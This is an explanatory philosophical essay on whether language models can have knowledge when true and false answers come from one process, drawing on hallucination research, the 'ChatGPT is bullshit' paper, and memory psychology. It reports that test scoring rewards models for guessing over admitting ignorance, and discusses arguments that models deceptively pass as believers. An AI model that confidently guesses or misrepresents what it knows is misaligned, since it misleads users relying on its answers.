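# Whether a language model that gets answers right and wrong by the same process can know anything

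## How a language model answers, and what knowing is taken to require

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask these chatbots factual questions, and the answers are fluent whether or not they are true. Whether the true answers amount to knowledge is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is and what it requires.

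A language model produces its true statements and its false ones by the same process, predicting text. Some philosophers, including Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, make the shared-process argument that the true statements therefore express no knowledge either. Others make the parity reply that human perception and memory also produce both truth and error by one process, yet we still say that people know things. On this view, an argument that denied knowledge to the model would also deny it to us.

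### From question to answer

"What is the capital of Australia?" is an easy question for a language model because a vast number of texts name Canberra. "What is Adam Kalai's birthday?" is hard because presumably few texts, if any, give the birthday of Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. A model answers both questions by the same steps, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*.

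The software first places the question after a standing instruction from the developer, such as to be concise. It then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the network revises every token's list using the tokens before it. The list for "Australia", for example, can come to reflect that the question is about a capital. Researchers call a token's list at a given layer a hidden state.

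How the layers change the lists depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) contrasts the weights, which are comparatively permanent, with the activity inside the network, which is temporary and belongs to one computation. Answering a question doesn't change the weights.

From the last hidden state the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If *u*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

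*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ)

where τ is a setting known as the temperature. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy case in which only four words can follow "So long and thanks for". At a temperature of 1, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

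There are several ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same text always gets the same continuation. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the draw favor the most probable tokens more strongly. In the toy case, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the top word's probability from 44% to 59%, and lowering it to 0.1 raises that probability to 95%.

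The table below shows the formula applied to the two questions, with each answer treated as a single token and 29 February ignored. The figures at temperature 1 are invented.

| Possible answer | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 99.2% | 90% | 69% |
| Sydney | 0.8% | 8% | 21% |
| Melbourne | 0.05% | 2% | 10% |
| 1 January | 13% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Each of the other 364 dates | 0.24% | 0.27% | 0.27% |

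For the capital of Australia, the model gives almost all the probability to Canberra, which is correct. For the birthday, it spreads the probability almost evenly across the calendar, with a small bump on 1 January, perhaps because that date is common in text. Lowering the temperature makes both answers more predictable. Under greedy decoding, this imaginary model would be equally consistent on both questions, always outputting "Canberra" for the capital and "1 January" for the birthday.

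A real model behaved much like this one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

No step in the sequence compares the answer with the world. A chatbot that can search the web adds what it finds to the text, and then the same steps follow. This doesn't show that nothing of interest happens in the layers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it the redescription fallacy to infer, from the fact that developers trained a model to predict tokens, that predicting tokens is all it does. The steps above describe the route from question to answer, but not what the network computes along the way, or whether it computes the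 same sort of thing for Canberra as for the birthday.

### What training rewards

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 90% gets a penalty of about 0.11 (using natural logarithms), and one that gave it 8% gets about 2.5. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty.

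The penalty depends on what the text contains, whether or not it is true. A page that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital pushes the weights towards "Sydney". As Goldstein and Levinstein note, pretraining puts no direct pressure on the model to represent the truth. But it does put indirect pressure on the model, since most pages that name Australia's capital name the right city, and a model that predicts those pages well will tend to produce the right name.

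One might then blame a model's errors on errors in its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that this can't be the whole story, because pretraining on a text free of falsehoods would still lead to mistakes. Their proof compares producing an answer with the easier job of judging whether a given answer is valid. Any model can double as a judge, if we count an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Now test the judge on a mixture that is half valid answers and half random errors. The model's rate of error in producing answers is at least about twice its rate of error in judging them. (The exact bound subtracts two terms. Both are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are, on the whole, accurate.)

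When the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the judge has no pattern to go on and errs nearly half the time. Doubling that rate gives an error rate near 100% for the model, so if it names a date, the date will almost always be wrong. A related result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Such plausible falsehoods are usually called hallucinations, though some authors reject the word.

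These bounds concern a model fresh from pretraining. It could escape them by answering "I don't know" to everything. Later training could teach it to say so only in the right places, but the later stages reward a mixture of things. In instruction tuning, the model learns to predict good responses to sample requests. In preference alignment, a person or another model chooses between two responses to a request, and training makes the preferred one more probable, even if it is false. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a preference example about whether ketchup is a smoothie in which the chosen answer is false, and another in which the rejected answer to "What is malaria?" is an admission of ignorance. A further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, directly rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check. These problems are typically mathematical and seldom test facts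 such as people's birthdays.

The way tests are scored also encourages models to guess. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of its research, points out that a model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero on a test that counts only correct answers. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are training them to guess. That would explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates after being told to answer only if it knew, although nobody has established what caused those answers.

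### What knowing requires

The dispute is about propositional knowledge, which is knowing *that* something is the case, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Knowing how to ride a bicycle and knowing a person are different kinds of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) presents the traditional analysis, in which someone knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

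Knowledge requires truth. People who felt certain that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election did not know it, though it may be natural to say afterwards that they "knew" she would. Most philosophers think knowledge also requires outright belief, which is closer to being sure of something than to thinking it likely. A few deny that knowledge requires belief at all.

The justification requirement excludes lucky guesses. Suppose William flips a coin and, for no reason, confidently believes that it will land tails, and it does. His belief was true, but he did not know. The same goes for someone who guesses Kalai's birthday at random and happens to be right. Philosophers have long disagreed about what justification is. Some say it depends on the believer's evidence. Others, called process reliabilists, say it depends on whether the belief came from a process that yields mostly true beliefs.

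A justified true belief can fail to be knowledge. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gives two examples. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job and, without realising it, also has ten coins in his pocket. Smith had good grounds for his belief, but they concerned Jones's coins, while the belief is true because of Smith's own, and Smith plainly did not know it. Philosophers call examples with this structure Gettier cases.

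Philosophers have proposed many repairs to the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, and none has won general acceptance. Most agree that truth, belief and justification are each necessary and that knowledge excludes a certain kind of luck. Some also recognise a much weaker sense of "know", though the philosophical argument is about the stronger one. A teacher asked how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may count those who answer "Vienna" and ignore their reasons. In that weaker sense, a model that correctly names the capital of Australia seems to know it.

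### Storing, believing and knowing

Whether a language model stores a fact, whether it believes it, and whether it knows it are three separate questions that are easy to confuse. A printed atlas stores the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but nobody thinks the atlas believes it. A person convinced that the capital is Sydney has a belief but not knowledge.

Researchers call factual information stored in a model's weights "parametric knowledge", whether or not it is knowledge in the philosopher's sense. A model can store a fact and still fail to give it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed there. They counted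 it as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly, two asking for one half of the fact in different wordings and two asking for the other half. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and another which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% unless they could work through intermediate steps before answering.

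So a wrong answer is poor evidence that the fact is missing. A model that outputs "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital may still have "Canberra" in its weights. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about probabilities, noting that the right answer may be ranked so low that greedy decoding never selects it.

Believing something requires more than storing information. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence that models have the dispositions. We also can't read a model's beliefs directly from its probabilities. If a model assigns 90% to "Canberra", it is predicting the next token. That probability would drop if the model were likely to begin with "The", as in "The capital is Canberra",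 even if what it represents about Australia stayed the same.

Researchers use the word "know" loosely. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, trace much of this looseness to a test from 2019 on which a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is ___". A model can pass that test and then name Hamburg when the wording changes. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two groups prefer different definitions of knowledge. Calderon and colleagues' standard is stricter than filling one gap, but it too concerns only whether the answers are right and does not address belief or justification. A computer scientist who reports that a model knows the capital of Australia and a philosopher who denies it may therefore agree about everything the model does. Both can accept that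 the name Canberra is in the weights and that the model reliably produces it, but the philosopher doubts that producing it this way meets the conditions for knowledge.

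## The argument that a shared process leaves no knowledge

Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, put this doubt most clearly in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2024. They think the word "hallucination" misdescribes what a language model does. One of their main reasons is that a model arrives at its true statements in the same way as its false ones. The shared-process argument starts from this claim, although they say little about knowledge itself.

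### Hard and soft bullshit

They propose the word "bullshit" instead, in the sense that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave it in *On Bullshit* (2005). Liars say what they believe to be false, so they have to keep track of the truth, which bullshitters don't bother to do. A student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound knowledgeable is bullshitting, and so is a candidate who says whatever will please the voters. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about the article, reproduces a passage in which Frankfurt says that "bullshit need not be false" and that bullshitters deceive us about what they are up to.

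Hicks and colleagues notice that Frankfurt's own examples don't all involve such deception. Fania Pascal, who was unwell, told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She wasn't trying to mislead him about how much she knew about injured dogs. So Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft bullshit, in which the speaker doesn't care whether the words are true, from hard bullshit, in which the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his or her aims.

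Hicks and colleagues are confident that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it has no intention to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they presumably reflect its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text. Hicks and colleagues admit that a rock has no intention to convey truths either, and nobody calls a rock a bullshitter. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and appears to make statements of its own.

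Hicks and colleagues argue more tentatively for hard bullshit. Training shapes a model somewhat as natural selection shapes an animal, and some philosophers think a function acquired this way is directed at a goal, much as an intention is. ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech. If that counts as an intention, it is an intention to pass for a speaker with beliefs and purposes, which would be deceptive. They also appeal to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They think we will predict ChatGPT's behavior better if we treat it as wanting to seem like a person than if we treat it as wanting to tell the truth.

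The argument doesn't require ChatGPT to be wrong often. Hicks and colleagues accept that true sentences will be more likely continuations than false ones if the people who wrote the training text were right more often than chance. But human bullshitters can also be right more often than chance, and including some truth helps make their bullshit convincing.

### Right and wrong answers alike

People who hallucinate experience something that isn't there. A language model doesn't perceive anything, so Hicks and colleagues say it can't misperceive. Their Scientific American article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, contrasts ChatGPT with Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating towards him. Macbeth's eyesight normally connects him to the world, but here it has failed. ChatGPT, they say, never tries to represent the world, so nothing comparable has failed when it outputs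 a falsehood.

The journal article adds a second objection, that a model's false outputs don't come from an abnormal form of its usual process. Hicks and colleagues write, "The very same process occurs when its outputs happen to be true." By contrast, some philosophers of perception, the disjunctivists, hold that hallucinating is a different kind of state from seeing.

Hicks and colleagues have a similar complaint about "confabulation", the term that the technology writer Benj Edwards prefers. In psychology, people confabulate when they fill a gap in their memory with something made up, without meaning to deceive anyone. Hicks and colleagues object that the term suggests a model fills in gaps only when it gets things wrong. They argue that it is also predicting the next token when it gets things right, and that where it does track the truth, it does so "indirectly, and incidentally".

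"ChatGPT is bullshit" concludes that "the inaccuracies show that it is bullshitting, even when it's right." The paper thus treats a model's errors as evidence about its correct answers. The errors it describes come from the chatbots of 2023. For example, a lawyer prepared a brief with ChatGPT and then discovered that most of the cases in it did not exist. But if the inference is good, it applies equally to a model that seldom makes such errors.

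### The argument in steps

To get from here to a conclusion about knowledge, we have to supply some steps that Hicks and colleagues leave unstated. The argument might run as follows:

1. A language model produces its true statements and its false ones by one process.
2. When one process produces both true and false statements, the true ones are true by accident.
3. A statement that is true by accident does not express knowledge.
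4. Therefore, a language model's true statements do not express knowledge.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Few philosophers would dispute that a belief that is true only by accident is not knowledge. William guessed correctly that the coin would land tails, but he did not know it would. A model's correct answers might also be lucky in the subtler way of Gettier cases, but the luck at issue here is cruder, more like William's. A model does follow the same steps from question to answer each time, though its layers may do quite different things for Canberra and for a birthday. The argument depends mostly on the premise that a process that sometimes produces falsehoods produces truths only by accident.

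The argument does support the claim that a correct answer doesn't show that the model had the fact stored. If a model outputs "1 January" whenever it lacks a person's birthday, it will be right about the people born on that day, and those answers will look the same as answers that drew on a stored fact. This claim is easy to confuse with the stronger conclusion that the model knows nothing.

How widely the modest conclusion applies depends on how easy the answers are to guess. Suppose a model has stored half of the facts on a test, always answers correctly from those, and guesses at random on the rest. On yes-or-no questions, half its guesses succeed, so a third of its correct answers are lucky guesses. On birthdays, 1 guess in 365 succeeds, so 1 correct answer in 366 is a lucky guess. But if the model has stored only 1% of the birthdays, about a fifth of its correct answers are lucky guesses.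 So one right answer to a question that is hard to guess can be good evidence of a stored fact, but we can't tell how good without some idea of how much the model has stored.

The strong conclusion is that the model has no knowledge to express, however many correct answers it gives. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) defends a view of this kind. It describes language models as "formal language models, not knowledge models". On this view, they recombine strings of characters from their training text, and the meaning of those strings can't matter to them. They can't even talk careless nonsense, because carelessness would require an internal state and a motivation. The view would therefore also rule out Hicks and colleagues' description of models as bullshitters.

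Hicks and colleagues stop short of the strong conclusion. They say that ChatGPT tracks the truth only incidentally and that there are strong reasons to doubt that it has beliefs it intends to share, a doubt that philosophers such as Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject. Neither claim follows from the modest conclusion, because if we can't tell from a correct answer whether the model stored a fact, we can't use that answer to show that it didn't.

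### A clock, a thermometer and an encyclopedia

Some simpler devices also produce truth and error by one process, and they help to test whether the truths must be accidental.

The first case is a stopped clock. OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, quotes Bertrand Russell's 1948 example of a man who looks at such a clock just when it happens to be right. He forms a true belief about the time, but he doesn't know the time. The clock shows three o'clock all day by the same process, so when it really is three o'clock, the clock is right by accident. It would have shown the same thing at four. The shared-process argument is correct about this case, and about a model that outputs "1 January" for every birthday it has not stored.

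A thermometer might work normally above 0°C but stick at 0 whenever the air is colder. It would read 20 at 20°C and 0 at −10°C. Both readings would come from the same process, in which the liquid expands or contracts as far as it can and its top marks a number on the scale. But the reading of 20 would not be an accident, because the thermometer would have read 15 if the temperature had been 15°C.

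The same thermometer can also be right more or less by accident. When the air is at exactly 0°C, it reads 0, but it would also have read 0 on a much colder day. So to decide whether a true reading is accidental, we have to ask what that reading depended on, not whether the instrument ever errs.

A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that the thermometer has two processes, one when the liquid moves freely and another when it sticks. But if we divide processes this finely, we can no longer assume that a language model has only one. Perhaps it does one thing when the training text mentions a fact thousands of times and another when the text never mentions it. Whether the model's true and false answers share a process is then an open question. If we instead say that the thermometer has a single process, it shows that a process can produce errors without its correct results being accidental.

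An encyclopedia with misprints is closer to a language model, since it contains text. Suppose its entry for Australia correctly gives the capital as Canberra, but a misprint in its entry for Turkey gives Istanbul instead of Ankara. A clerk answers questions by finding the country in alphabetical order and reading out the name after "Capital", without ever checking the answer against the world. Someone watching the clerk would see no difference between how the true answer and the false one were produced.

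But the true answer is not true by accident. An editor found out what the capital was and put "Canberra" on the page, and if Australia had a different capital, the page would very probably have a different name on it. So one procedure can produce errors and still draw on stored truths. This case also answers the complaint in the Scientific American article that nothing in a model's process checks whether the text is true. Nothing in the lookup does either, because the editors did the checking when they compiled the book.

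If this encyclopedia has no entry for a country, the clerk comes back with nothing, whereas a language model that lacks an answer will often make up a plausible one. To make the comparison fairer, suppose a printer replaced some missing pages with invented entries in the same typeface. A correct answer then doesn't show that it came from an original page, since the printer may have guessed well. So the modest conclusion holds for this book, but the strong one still fails because the clerk often reads from the original pages that remain.

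These cases show only that the errors a process produces don't make its correct results accidental, so someone who denies that a language model knows anything needs a different reason. The cases don't show that the model does know anything, since nobody thinks that the encyclopedia knows the capital of Australia or that the thermometer knows the temperature.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that knowledge requires access to the reasons why information is well founded. People can justify the reasoning on which their knowledge rests, but models lack this access. The paper describes them as "reliable transmission mechanisms" for information that people have already reasoned out. This requirement has nothing to do with a shared process, because a model that transmitted other people's conclusions without error would also fail it.

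### Infallibility, indifference or nothing inside

The simplest premise that might repair the argument is that knowledge can come only from a process that never errs. It then wouldn't matter that the thermometer's reading of 20 was no accident. But this premise would also leave people knowing very little. Hicks and colleagues sometimes write as though they wanted such a guarantee, as when they say that training a model on a database makes it more likely to reproduce the information there "but by no means ensures that it will". Yet they don't hold people to this standard, since they describe Macbeth's perception as "almost always reliable" and still count it as connecting him to the world.

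Hicks and colleagues would more likely appeal to indifference to truth, since that is what makes something bullshit. The indifference they need is only a lack of concern for truth, which is why the rock was a problem for them. But the thermometer has no concern for truth either, and its reading of 20 is not an accident. Indifference also doesn't rule out knowledge in people. A car salesman who would say anything to close a sale may tell a customer that the car has four doors, knowing that it does but not caring whether what he says is true.

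Indifference could instead mean that the output doesn't depend on the facts. The stopped clock is indifferent in this sense, so it is right only by accident. If a model were this indifferent about everything, the argument would succeed. But that doesn't follow from the fact that the model predicts tokens. A model's answer about Australia's capital depends on its training text, which mostly depends on what the capital is. Its answer about an unrecorded birthday doesn't depend on the birthday.

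*The Polite Liar* (2025) applies Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth to the reward that shapes a system. On this reading, a system is bullshitting, whatever its intentions, if its reward doesn't depend on truth. That description fits pretraining and partly fits preference alignment, but not the stage that rewards correct answers to checkable problems. Training with a reward that doesn't depend on truth can still produce answers that depend on it, as pretraining does for questions about capital cities.

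*Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a "Bullshit Index" to measure how indifferent a model is to truth. Such an index would have little use if every model that predicts tokens were completely indifferent. If the index measures what it is meant to, finding out how indifferent a model is requires testing it.

The remaining candidate premise is that models represent nothing. In the Scientific American article, Hicks and colleagues write that there is "not much reason to think" that a chatbot's outputs are connected to any internal representation. This premise would be enough to show that models know nothing, since on most views a thing that represents nothing has no beliefs, and so has nothing that could be knowledge. But the argument would then no longer depend on the shared process, because a model with no representations would know nothing even if all its answers were true.

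### Whether transformers can know at all

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) base their whole argument on the absence of representation. They are replying to OpenAI's work on hallucination, which they read as blaming the errors on tests that reward guessing. They attribute the errors to the transformer itself, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and conclude that transformers "cannot know at all in the epistemic sense".

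Ackermann and Emanuilov begin with how a model places words in relation to one another. It puts "Socrates", "Plato" and "Athens" close together because the words often occur together in text. They say that the result, which they call a "pseudo-ontology", is a map of relations among words and contains nothing about the people or the city. Training then rewards the model for continuing text coherently, and a coherent continuation can be true or false.

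Where the training text is dense, as it is for well-known names and dates, the model's continuation will often be accurate. Where the text is sparse, the model still has to continue, so it produces something in the right form, such as a biography of a scholar who never existed. The model can't detect the difference, because a gap in the training text produces only a weaker statistical signal, and no state inside the model corresponds to not knowing. A model can learn to output "I don't know", but Ackermann and Emanuilov regard that as one more pattern of words, triggered by contexts that resemble those in which it appeared during training.

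They also cite an experiment with a program they call the Licensing Oracle, which sits outside the model, checks each proposed answer against a structured database, and blocks any it can't validate. They tested it on questions about American rivers and about philosophers. Every answer it let through was correct, and performance on the two subjects differed by less than 2%. They report that without the Oracle, the model kept giving false answers even after prompting or fine-tuning had made it aware that it could abstain.

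This is good evidence that an external checker can stop false answers from reaching a user, but not much evidence about what the model knows. Suppose a schoolgirl takes a geography quiz and her teacher, who has the answer key, crosses out every mistake before anyone else sees the paper. The remaining answers will all be correct, whether she knows a lot of geography or hardly any.

The distinction between dense and sparse regions also counts against the shared-process argument. If answers tend to be accurate where the text is dense and invented where it is sparse, the accurate ones aren't accidental. They resemble the thermometer's readings above zero. Ackermann and Emanuilov can still deny that these answers express knowledge, but only because they think the model represents nothing, not because it sometimes errs.

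They support that claim mostly by describing how a transformer learns. It learns from text alone, so they infer that it models text and not the world. This inference is too quick, because a historian who has learned about ancient Athens entirely from books has still learned about a city. The historian does bring things to the books that a model may lack, including a lifetime of dealing with actual cities. But we have to look inside a network trained on text to find out whether it represents what the text is about. Goldstein and Levinstein reviewed work that does this and found strong evidence that models represent the world.

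Ackermann and Emanuilov make a stronger point when they say that a model has to output something. But "I don't know" is also an output, and its significance depends on its cause. If the model produces it only when a question resembles training examples that people answered that way, it is little evidence of what the model has stored. If the model produces it because it has failed to find the fact, then something inside the model distinguishes having a fact from lacking it. Experiments can establish which of these happens, but the design of the transformer alone can't.

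### Judging the output

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan replied to Hicks and colleagues in 2025 that we should decide what counts as bullshit by the output, not the process behind it. The philosopher Jeremy Wyatt sets out their case in *Output first*, a set of slides for a talk. Gunkel and Coghlan agree that language models sometimes produce bullshit, by which they mean text with flaws such as falsity, exaggeration or pseudo-profundity, but they deny that everything a model produces is bullshit.

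Gunkel and Coghlan argue that it is misleading to call some language models wholly indifferent to truth, because their developers fine-tune them for correctness and they appear to track the truth. They also think that comparing a model to a human bullshitter treats it too much like a person. A human bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, whereas it is highly contentious whether a language model could care about anything.

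They also object that Hicks and colleagues' account doesn't distinguish good outputs from bad ones. Wyatt illustrates this with two examples. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that the author had missed. Hicks and colleagues have to call both outputs bullshit, though most people would apply the word only to the list.

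Wyatt does not regard these reasons as decisive, since a more sophisticated account of the process might also separate the list from the review. Hicks and colleagues could also reply that soft bullshit requires only that concern for truth be absent, so the term doesn't attribute a mental state to the machine. And since they mean to classify an activity, they can accept that Claude's review was useful and still call it bullshit. The objection about fine-tuning is harder for them to answer, because if training for correctness makes a model's answers depend more closely on what is correct, it is less plausible that the model tracks the truth only "incidentally".

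Judging the output is not enough to settle whether a model knows something, though. William's "tails" was true, but the way he arrived at it is why we deny that he knew it. So Gunkel and Coghlan may be right that a model's correct answers aren't bullshit, and those answers could still express no knowledge.

A speaker can also bullshit about something they know. Wyatt proposes that a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims, and applies this to an example from the philosopher Florian Cova. A tourist in Nice points at a menu and asks what the dish is, and the waiter replies that it is the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence. The dish is sardines in oil. On this account, the waiter's answer was bullshit because it didn't help the tourist choose a meal, though the waiter presumably knew the dish was sardines.

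Wyatt does refer to the process when defining the activity of bullshitting. On this definition, something is bullshitting when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. A model inventing birthdays would meet the definition, but a model naming capital cities probably would not, even if it occasionally named the wrong one. The same goes for a person who learned the capitals at school but occasionally says that Australia's is Sydney.

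## Truth and error in human perception and memory

People also get things right and wrong by the same process. A woman who recognises her friend across the street by his face will occasionally wave at a stranger. She usually remembers where she parked, but sometimes she walks confidently to the wrong row. If a process that produces errors could never produce knowledge, she wouldn't know where her car was even when she remembered correctly.

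The parity reply turns cases like hers against the shared-process argument. It might run as follows:

1. Human perception and memory sometimes produce errors.
2. So if a process that sometimes produces errors can't produce knowledge, people know nothing through perception or memory.
3. People know a great deal through perception and memory.
4. Therefore, a process that sometimes produces errors can produce knowledge.

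If this is right, the shared-process argument has a false premise, presumably that a process which produces both true and false statements produces the true ones only by accident.

Most philosophers already accept something like the reply's conclusion. Bernecker (2017) explains in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* that infallibilists think a justified belief can't be false. Few epistemologists agree with them, because our evidence hardly ever guarantees that a belief is true.

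If a sceptic denies that people know much through perception or memory, then saying that language models know nothing is no criticism of them, because their users are in the same position. A more promising objection is that people get things right and wrong by different processes. Another is that people have something else that makes up for their errors, and that models lack it.

### Seeing and hallucinating

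Someone who sees a bar stool and someone who hallucinates one may both be unable to tell, from the experience alone, whether they are seeing or hallucinating. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example and describes a natural explanation, the common-factor view. On this view, both people have the same kind of experience, but only the first person's experience is connected to a stool in the right way.

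Disjunctivists deny that seeing something and hallucinating it are the same kind of experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009), many of them think that the objects we see are literally part of our experience. On this view, a hallucination of a stool has no stool in it, so it differs in nature from seeing one, even if the person can't tell. In 1967, J. M. Hinton, who first set out the position clearly, wrote that when we say we seem to see a flash of light, we report only that either we see a flash or we are having the illusion of one. The view takes its name from this "either … or", which logicians call a disjunction. Hinton saw no reason to assume that the report describes some event that happens in both cases.

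The dispute matters for knowledge because of an argument that John McDowell, another disjunctivist, set out to show how it could be resisted. On this argument, a hallucination can be indistinguishable from seeing, so whatever separates the two must lie outside the person's point of view and can't improve their grounds for a belief. Someone who sees a stool therefore has no better grounds for believing it is there than someone who hallucinates one. The shared-process argument is similar in that its premise is that the good and bad cases have something in common, and its conclusion is that the good case is no better.

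McDowell answers that two experiences can differ from the person's point of view even if the person can't tell them apart. When we see a stool, we are directly aware of the fact that it is there, which gives us grounds that no hallucination could. Process reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman can accept the common factor but say that things outside our point of view, such as the reliability of our eyesight, help justify our beliefs. Others think that the two people are equally justified but that only the one who sees the stool meets the further conditions for knowledge.

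The common-factor view makes the parity reply easy to defend. On this view, we have the same kind of experience when we know that there is a stool and when we wrongly believe there is one, and the difference lies in how the experience is connected to the world. Likewise, a model's answer "Canberra" could be connected to the facts in a way that its answer "3 July" is not, even if the model computes both in the same way.

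Defenders of the shared-process argument can use disjunctivism to reply that seeing and hallucinating are different things, whereas a model does exactly the same thing when it is right and when it is wrong. Hicks and colleagues draw a contrast like this when they mention the disjunctivists. But if two states can differ in kind when nobody can tell them apart from the inside, a model's true and false answers might differ in kind too, however alike they look. "It predicted the next token" might be like Hinton's report about the flash, true whether the model recalls a fact or invents one.

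The philosopher Paul Snowdon points out that "X wrote down either 2 or an odd prime" is an either-or statement, yet it is equivalent to "X wrote down a prime", which describes a single kind of number. So we can't count a model's processes from how we describe them, because an "either … or" may describe only one process and a single phrase may cover two.

Disjunctivism also has little bearing on the mistakes people make most often. The woman who waves at a stranger sees a real person, rather than hallucinating one, and misidentifies him by the same means that usually let her recognize her friend. Disjunctivists can accept this, which is all the parity reply requires. Their view is also controversial. Fish (2017) reports in *Disjunctivism* that opponents argue it conflicts with the psychology of vision.

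### Words that were not on the list

Memory is a better comparison than eyesight for a question about the capital of Australia. Most people who know the answer remember it from something they were told or read, rather than from anything they saw for themselves.

Psychologists now think that recall is reconstructive, which means that people put a memory together when they need it, using pieces they stored separately and filling in the rest from what they know about the world. Philosophers had long thought of remembering as retrieving a copy. Plato, for example, compared memory to a block of wax that keeps the impression of a seal.

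Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott showed in 1995 how easily this produces errors. They read students lists of words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", all associated with a word that was not on the list, in this case "sleep". The students then wrote down the words they could recall. In the first experiment, which used lists of 12 words, they recalled the missing word 40% of the time. In the second, which drew on a larger set of 24 lists of 15 words, they recalled it 55% of the time. On a later test they accepted the missing words about as often as words they had heard, and they often said they remembered hearing the missing ones.

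The rate of false recall depends heavily on the list. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*. For some lists, 60% or more of the subjects recalled the missing word, but other lists were much less effective. Because all the lists were designed to mislead, these figures don't measure how often people's memories are wrong in everyday life.

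The students' correct answers raise the same question as a model's. Suppose one of them correctly recalls "bed". If she wouldn't have written it down without hearing it, it seems fair to say she knows it was on the list, even though she also wrongly recalled "sleep". But if she would have written down any word closely associated with sleep, whether or not she had heard it, then she got "bed" right by luck. We can't tell which is true just from the fact that she got another word wrong while recalling in the same way.

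### Traces and simulations

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave the standard philosophical account of how remembering differs from being right by luck. On their 1966 causal theory, a person remembers an event only if she experienced it and that experience caused her to represent it now. The experience must do so through a memory trace, a state that it left in her and that lasted until she recalled the event.

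Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory?*, explain these conditions with the case of Roger, who attends a magic show and later loses all memory of it in an accident. The accident also leaves him prone to making up stories about his past. If one of these stories happens to match the show in every detail, Roger still isn't remembering it, because his being there played no part in producing the story. If he described the show to his friend Lane before the accident, and Lane describes it back to him afterwards, then the show did help to cause what Roger now says about it. But it did so through Lane and not through a memory trace in Roger, so he has relearned about the show and doesn't remember it.

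Psychologists say people such as Roger confabulate. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, describes a real patient with a severe head injury. When a doctor asked what he had done the day before, he said he had won a running race and that his prize was a piece of meat, which had been put on his right knee. He had in fact been a runner and had once injured that knee in a race.

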